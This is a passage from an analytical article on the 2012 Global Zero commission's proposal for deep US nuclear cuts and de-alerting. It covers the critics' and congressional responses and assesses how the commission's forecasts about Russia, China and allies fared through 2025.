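That argument is convincing for a leader deciding whether to start a war, but the danger Warner described comes from a leader who thinks war is coming anyway and compares being hit by 37 warheads with being hit by several hundred. That leader has a strong reason to strike first. The commission's best protection against this was to keep most of the deployed American warheads on submarines at sea, where an early attack would gain little. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon told Congress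 in 2012 that even a large increase in Russian forces would hardly affect the American ability to retaliate, mainly because of the submarines. Russia depended more on land-based missiles, so its leaders would be under more pressure to act quickly.

### An attack on an ally

Schneider's most specific objection was that after a surprise nuclear attack on an ally, the United States could not retaliate with nuclear weapons for one to three days. He thought allies would find this hard to accept, and recalled that South Korea had demanded immediate assurances of American support after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006.

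The gap would matter most in an attack without warning. In a crisis that built up over a week, the president could order the weapons readied before anyone had fired. The commission believed that even after a surprise attack, conventional forces could in many cases defeat regional enemies without the United States preparing nuclear weapons.

How much the delay weakens deterrence depends on what deters an attacker. Payne quoted a Japanese defense minister, Fumio Kyuma, who wanted the United States to promise ten nuclear bombs for every one dropped on Japan. Kyuma wanted retaliation to be certain and large, and a strike two days later could be both. But an ally under attack also needs the enemy's remaining missiles destroyed before they are launched, and two days is far too long for that. The commission left that task to conventional weapons and interceptors, so its answer to the allies depended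 on how well those worked.

### More time without slower weapons

Payne's claim that fast missiles give a president more time is much stronger for submarines than for the vulnerable Minuteman. A submarine on alert can fire in 15 minutes but can also stay hidden for weeks, so the American president doesn't have to rush the decision to use it. Once the Minuteman missiles were gone, slowing the submarines' launch would therefore do little to ease the time pressure on the president. The main benefit would be that Russian leaders would have less reason to fear a surprise attack and to launch on a false warning.

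Deaile and Mauroni denied that there was a deadline, arguing that a president in doubt could wait for clear evidence. A president could wait, but that means accepting the possible loss of the Minuteman force. If the country can accept that loss, it doesn't need the ability to launch on warning.

Brown and Lewis suggested lengthening decision time directly. They shared the worry that physical changes to the weapons could add pressure in a crisis, especially if war plans stayed the same. They wanted the president to stop requiring a prompt response and to order the military to plan, deploy and train for retaliation days after an attack. Some forces would stay on alert, mainly so that the president could take time to confirm an attack and identify the attacker.

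This would avoid the race to re-alert and require no inspections. It would also help Russia less, because Russia could not see the new orders and would still face missiles that could be launched within minutes. The proposal therefore guards better against a mistaken American launch than a mistaken Russian one.

### The 2015 commission

Cartwright chaired a second Global Zero commission, on nuclear risk reduction, and he and Blair presented its proposals at the United Nations on 30 April 2015. The commission's members were former military leaders, defense ministers and security experts from 12 countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, according to the Simons Foundation, Global Zero's main sponsor.

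The commission called on the United States and Russia to end launch on warning immediately. According to Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert*, they would then take 20 percent of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year and all of them within ten years. At the alert levels of 2012, the first 20 percent would have been about 180 warheads on each side. Later, all nuclear-armed countries would agree to keep their weapons off high alert.

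The 2012 commission had argued that the two countries could relax because war between them was so unlikely. By 2015 Russia had seized Crimea, and Cartwright and Dvorkin now gave tension as the reason to act. They cited reports that Russian officials had advised President Vladimir Putin to consider putting the nuclear arsenal on alert during that crisis. They proposed that the two presidents first give up launch on warning and stop exercises that practiced it, leaving detailed verification until relations improved. Postponing verification made the first step easier to take, though it also made the commitment easier to break.

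More than 75 former officials, military commanders and experts backed the plan. Board members of NTI, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, welcomed it and said moving to a dyad might make it easier to take weapons off alert. Deaile and Mauroni dismissed the plan as a step toward Global Zero's real aim of disarmament. They objected to the term "hair-trigger" because only the president can order a launch and no single officer can carry it out. These rules guard against an unauthorized launch, but not against a valid order that the president gives because of a false warning.

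President Obama's secretary of state, John Kerry, told a UN conference in April 2015 that the United States had already reduced the alert status of its arsenal. An official report listed the conversion of every Minuteman to a single warhead as one of the major steps. The conversion makes each missile a less attractive target but does not slow its launch. A letter published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asked Kerry and the defense secretary to explain what they had done to reduce readiness.

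In 2013, Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it, and later administrations also kept that ability. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration again rejected de-alerting, repeating the argument that it would leave the missiles vulnerable and force a rush to re-alert. In the 2022 review, the Biden administration said that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

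## Official and expert reactions, and how the report's forecasts fared

Cartwright presented the report on 16 May 2012, while the Obama administration was finishing its own study of how many nuclear weapons it needed. Butler listed three options that officials were reportedly weighing for deployed strategic warheads: 1,000 to 1,100, 700 to 800, or 300 to 400. The commission's figure of 450 was within the overall range. Blair later told the House Armed Services Committee that, as he understood it, officials had also considered a posture in which weapons would need 48 hours to become ready for launch.

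The report also came out during a fight in Congress. Two days later, the Republican-controlled House passed a defense bill that could block even the New START reductions unless the administration spent more on nuclear weapons projects. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House had already warned that Obama might veto the bill.

### Opposition and support

General Schwartz rejected eliminating the ICBMs on the day of the report's release. In June Michael Dunn, president of the Air Force Association, a private group that promotes the service, urged its members to read the report and then two of its critics, Payne and General Larry Welch, who had led Strategic Air Command and later the Air Force. Payne mocked the commissioners for opening with the claim that "security is mainly a state of mind," and answered that people under bombardment in Syria faced a physical threat. Welch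 said that "hope is not a plan" and that only hope supported the idea that American cuts would help eliminate other nuclear dangers.

Cartwright and Pickering denied holding the view Welch attacked. They told the Senate Appropriations Committee that it would be naive to expect countries seeking the bomb to give up because the United States had set a good example. They hoped cuts would persuade governments already opposed to proliferation to get tougher with those countries.

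Welch's other objection was harder to answer. He said that the United States used its nuclear weapons "every second of every day" because they prevented attacks, so they were not useless just because nobody had fired one. The commissioners had written that the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed the "irrelevance" of nuclear forces to the threats of the new century. But the failure of nuclear weapons to prevent those attacks is poor evidence about whether they prevented others.

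Arms control groups were friendlier. In *Nuclear Shields, Dull Swords* (2012), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agreed with the commission's premise that American nuclear strategy had changed little since the Cold War. The commissioners also cited support from the *New York Times*, but in the passage Global Zero quoted, the newspaper endorsed 1,000 warheads, the campaign's earlier interim goal. The passage did not mention the figure of 900, the Minuteman missiles or alert levels.

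Most of the serving and recently retired commanders who spoke publicly opposed the report. At the House hearing in March 2013, Rogers entered a staff paper listing senior officials who disagreed with Global Zero. He named General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, and Kehler's predecessor, General Kevin Chilton, who had said in 2010 that he could not go below New START's 1,550 deployed warheads. Rogers asked what Blair knew that these officers did not. Blair replied that the argument should be judged on its logic.

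### The Senate hearing of July 2012

Feinstein chaired the appropriations subcommittee that funds the nuclear weapons laboratories and held a hearing on 25 July 2012 because their costs were rising fast. Two days earlier she had learned that refurbishing the B61 bomb would cost $8 billion, twice the original estimate. The price of a new uranium plant in Tennessee had risen from $600 million to $6 billion. Alexander, the senior Republican, accepted that money was short but did not want the country left with "a collection of wet matches." Cartwright and Pickering testified for the commission, and Payne testified against its proposals.

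Tester asked Cartwright what had changed since he endorsed the triad three years earlier. Cartwright cited improvements in defenses and conventional weapons. He added that the delivery systems and factories all needed renewal over the next 10 to 15 years, so this was the time to reconsider them. The weapons were already aging in 2009, so the need for renewal explains why he revisited the question, but his case for changing his answer depended on the new technology.

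Feinstein asked whether an agreement could dissuade Russia from building a new ICBM with up to ten warheads. Cartwright suggested that the United States reach the New START limits early, as Russia had, which might reduce Russia's interest in new weapons. Pickering thought the talks were unlikely to succeed quickly but were worth the effort. Payne saw "a real disconnect" between the commission's hopes for a treaty and Russia's plans, which included several new missiles, a stealth bomber and a nationwide missile defense.

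### Whether the report urged unilateral cuts

In his story on the launch, Butler wrote that the proposal called for cuts "either unilaterally or through negotiations with Russia." The report supports this description. On the first page, the commissioners wrote that the two countries could act together through matching presidential orders or negotiate a treaty, or that the steps could be "implemented unilaterally." The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Global Zero Questions for Chuck Hagel* (2013) quoted this sentence and a later passage in which the commissioners called acting alone a "less good approach" but said "a strong case" could be made for "unilateral deep U.S. cuts."

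Two months after the launch, Cartwright and Pickering told the senators that the commission "does not call for unilateral cuts" and that negotiation was "the only valid and useful approach." They did allow some unilateral steps, such as following Russia below the New START limit to give Moscow less reason to build back up. Calling negotiation the only valid approach went further than the report, which had said there was a strong case for acting unilaterally.

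The commissioners preferred a negotiated agreement and considered unilateral cuts a defensible second choice. Critics exaggerated when they called this a recommendation to disarm alone. But four of the commissioners also overstated their defense in January 2013. They answered the charge that they supported unilateral disarmament by writing, "Nothing could be further from the truth," and did not mention the "strong case."

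They issued that statement because Obama had nominated Hagel as secretary of defense. Hagel's critics also objected that matching presidential orders would bypass the Senate, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of those voting.

At his confirmation hearing on 31 January, Hagel said he did not agree with "any recommendation" for unilateral reductions, and that cuts should be bilateral, negotiated and verifiable. *Senators Press Hagel on Nuclear Views*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Senator Jeff Sessions then went through the report's contents with him, including the loss of 76 nuclear B-52s. Hagel replied that the report was illustrative, "proposing nothing." The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, called his answers misleading.

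Hagel's position on unilateral cuts was close to the commission's stated preference, but he was wrong to claim that the report proposed nothing. The commissioners had described the size and make-up of the force as "illustrative", and Cartwright and Pickering had told senators that the commission called on both countries to negotiate down to 900 weapons. The Senate confirmed Hagel in February, 58 to 41.

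Blair defended Hagel at the House hearing in March. When Representative Richard Nugent read Hagel's statement and asked whether he agreed, Blair said he did. He added that the two countries had cut their arsenals from 70,000 weapons to about 16,000 mostly through unilateral decisions, because no treaty had ever limited either side's total stockpile. The commission's plan would therefore have put more weapons under negotiated limits than any earlier agreement.

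Nugent and Payne cited the parallel pledges that the American and Soviet presidents made in 1991, without a treaty or inspections, to withdraw many tactical weapons. Payne said that Russia had since broken its pledges by its own account, keeping nuclear artillery and deploying the nuclear-capable Iskander missile. Blair accepted that the exceptions were significant, but replied that the pledges had served the urgent purpose of bringing Soviet weapons back to Russia within months, before other countries or criminals could take them. Both men's evidence supported inspections for deeper cuts, yet Blair's 2018 plan no longer required Russia to match the American cuts.

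### Obama's guidance of June 2013

After his review, Obama announced on 19 June 2013 that the United States could be secure with up to one-third fewer deployed strategic warheads than New START allowed. That would leave 1,000 to 1,100 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

| Issue | Commission, 2012 | Obama's guidance, 2013 |
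|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads | 450 | About 1,000 to 1,100, through talks with Russia |
| Delivery systems | Submarines and bombers | The full triad |
| Tactical weapons in Europe | Eliminate | Keep until NATO decides otherwise |
| Launch readiness | 24 to 72 hours | No change |
| Reserve warheads | 450 | Fewer, but no fixed number |

Some of the Obama administration's reasoning was similar to the report's. Officials accepted that a surprise disarming attack was "exceedingly remote," and told the military to study which tasks conventional weapons could take over. They also hoped to keep fewer reserve warheads by designing parts that would work in more than one weapon, much as Cartwright had described to Feinstein.

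Kristensen, in *Falling Short of Prague*, thought the changes were small and mostly brought policy into line with existing practice. The one-third cut would move warheads into storage without requiring anyone to destroy them. Officials had examined further de-alerting and rejected it for the same reasons as their predecessors. They also told the military to keep "significant counterforce capabilities," the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and other military power. This requires a larger force than the commission wanted.

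In written answers to the House committee after the March hearing, Blair correctly predicted that Obama would keep the triad, the option of launching on warning and the option of using nuclear weapons first. Russia did not take up Obama's offer of further cuts, so even those modest cuts never happened.

### Whether Russia was still an adversary

The commissioners wrote that the risk of nuclear confrontation with Russia or China "belongs to the past, not the future." Payne gave the Senate a list, compiled by Schneider, of nuclear threats that Russian leaders had made since 2007. In August 2008 General Anatoly Nogovitsyn said Poland was making itself a target. In May 2012, two weeks before the commission reported, the chief of the Russian general staff spoke of pre-emptively striking missile defense sites in Europe. Blair answered in 2013 that Russia still relied on nuclear deterrence, but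 that deterrence no longer drove political relations between Russia and the United States.

Later events have supported Payne's view. Russia followed its seizure of Crimea with a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, President Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness, and Russian officials later made repeated nuclear threats. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in the war, so the commissioners may still be right that neither country could gain by starting a nuclear attack on the other. But their plan depended on both governments being willing to accept close inspection of every warhead, and the war made that far less likely.

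Cartwright and Pickering's forecast about Russian weapons was more accurate. They called a rapid Russian build-up "both financially and technically implausible," because Russia's arms industry had struggled to deliver what the government ordered. SIPRI estimated that Russia had about 4,300 warheads for its forces in January 2025, down from the roughly 5,000 that Butler reported in 2012. The ten-warhead missile that worried Feinstein, later named Sarmat, was years late when one apparently exploded in its silo during a test in September 2024.

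Russia did replace much of its old force, and it put more emphasis on shorter-range weapons. Cartwright had noticed this shift in 2012. He explained that Russia was more worried about enemies near its borders than about American ICBMs, and he considered the shift an opportunity for arms control. It also threatened Russia's neighbors, and in 2023 Russia announced that it had moved some tactical weapons into Belarus.

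### Whether allies would build their own

Payne warned that deep American cuts could cause the proliferation they were meant to prevent. Some allies had already said they would look for their own means of deterrence if they lost faith in the American promise to protect them, and one new nuclear state could lead to others. Andrew Krepinevich, the president of CSBA, raised similar doubts at the House hearing.

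Cartwright agreed that the promise was losing credibility, but for a different reason. He said allies feared short-range attacks by their neighbors, or a terrorist with a stolen bomb, and wondered whether a distant United States would respond. Blair cited South Korea to show how conventional forces could help. He said it had needed American tactical nuclear weapons until the 1980s to counter the North's artillery, but had since gained conventional superiority. In Europe, he said, Germany wanted the American bombs withdrawn, while the Baltic states wanted to keep them or to have American troops instead. The bombs stayed because NATO decides by consensus.

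No American ally has built its own bomb since 2012, but the United States has kept about four times as many warheads as the commission proposed, so Payne's prediction remains untested. Even with the larger arsenal, allies still had doubts. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. The United States responded with closer consultation and a visit by a missile submarine. This suggests Cartwright was right to think that allies care more about whether the United States will act than about the size of its stockpile, though cutting to 900 warheads then could still have alarmed them.

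### China's arsenal

The commission's worst forecast was about China. Cartwright and Pickering told the Senate that even if China surged, its arsenal was unlikely to grow much beyond 250 to 300 warheads. Blair told the House committee that China had fewer than 200, and that 300 was the most anyone projected for 2022. The official view was close to the commission's. Kehler, who opposed the commission's plan, had testified that he saw no sign of China seeking numerical parity with the United States or Russia.

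Krepinevich was less certain. He cited a published estimate of 240 Chinese warheads, but also a claim by Victor Esin, the retired Russian general who had written with Blair, that China might have 750 or more. He asked how confident American planners could be about the number of targets in China.

By the commission's target year of 2022, China's stockpile had passed the forecast, but not by a huge margin. SIPRI estimated 350 warheads and the Pentagon more than 400. The gap then widened quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that the stockpile had been in the low 600s through 2024 and still expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

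Cartwright and Pickering also argued that nobody could build up on this scale in secret. They were largely right. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos in northern and western China, before most of the new warheads existed. Blair had said that the United States would have years to adjust after such a buildup was detected.

The commission's force would have made adjusting difficult. Its target list assigned two warheads to each Chinese silo, so 300 new silos would need 600 more warheads, raising the total for China from 254 to 854. That is almost the whole arsenal of 900 and nearly twice the number deployed. Unless planners stopped aiming at silos, as Blair proposed in 2018, they would have needed new warheads. The commission had counted on Los Alamos to make about 20 plutonium pits a year, but in October 2024 the laboratory completed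 its first certified pit for the stockpile in more than a decade.

### Bringing other countries into talks

The commissioners thought that China could join arms control talks once the United States and Russia had each cut to between 500 and 1,000 weapons, and that other nuclear states would then find it harder to stay out. When Franks asked Blair who besides Russia would cut its weapons in response to American cuts, Blair said, "I don't think anyone would." He was relying on diplomatic pressure, which he expected deep cuts to strengthen.

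Krepinevich doubted that the size of the American nuclear arsenal mattered much to other countries. India, Pakistan and North Korea had become nuclear states while the two largest arsenals were shrinking. He thought they were responding to local rivals, domestic politics and American conventional strength.

Neither the United States nor Russia cut its arsenal to 1,000, so nobody has tested the commission's prediction directly. Blair gave some evidence against it when he told the House committee that in the early 1980s China had set conditions for joining talks, including cuts of 50 percent by the two larger powers. He said these conditions had "already been essentially met," yet China had not joined. In 2020 it refused to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. It held one round of arms control consultations with the United States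 in November 2023, then suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without any treaty limits. Global Zero, which had planned for every nuclear state to disarm by 2030, suspended its operations at the end of 2023.

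### The American force since 2012

The American stockpile has shrunk by about a quarter since the commission reported. The last official count was 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and SIPRI estimated that there were about 3,700 in January 2025, with 1,770 deployed. The reductions came mainly from the reserve, and the United States still has ICBMs, submarines, bombers and tactical bombs.

Official advice has also moved away from the Global Zero commission's. In 2013 Krepinevich warned that if the United States, Russia and China each had the same number of weapons, the United States could not match the other two together. A decade later, a bipartisan congressional commission on strategic posture focused its report on that problem. The chair was Madelyn Creedon, the former official who had testified in 2013 about the shrinking American stockpile. The members unanimously concluded that the United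 States had to prepare to deter Russia and China at the same time. They wanted to keep the triad, prepare to load reserve warheads onto missiles, and plan for new ICBMs that could carry several warheads each.

The new ICBM, Sentinel, is the Minuteman replacement that Cartwright's commission wanted to cancel. Its cost has weakened Tester's argument that land-based missiles are the cheapest part of the triad. In July 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate to about $141 billion, 81 percent more than in 2020, and delayed the program by several years. Sentinel alone will cost more than the $100 billion the commission had hoped to save on missiles, bombers and submarines together, though over a longer period. The Pentagon certified the missile as essential to national security and continued the program.
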